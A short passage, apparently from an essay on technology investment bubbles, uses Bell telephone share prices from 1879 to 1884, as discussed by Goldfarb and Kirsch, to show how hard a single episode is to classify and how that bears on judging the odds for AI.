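Even a single episode can be hard to classify. Shares in Bell's telephone company were hard to sell at $50 in mid-1879 but reached $600 within months. Shares in its successor rose from $145 in 1881 to $296 in 1883, fell to $150 in 1884, then recovered to between $200 and $230. Goldfarb and Kirsch ask whether this was a bubble, but can't say for certain who was buying or why. People who count it as a bubble will draw different odds for AI from this history than people who count it as a bumpy success.
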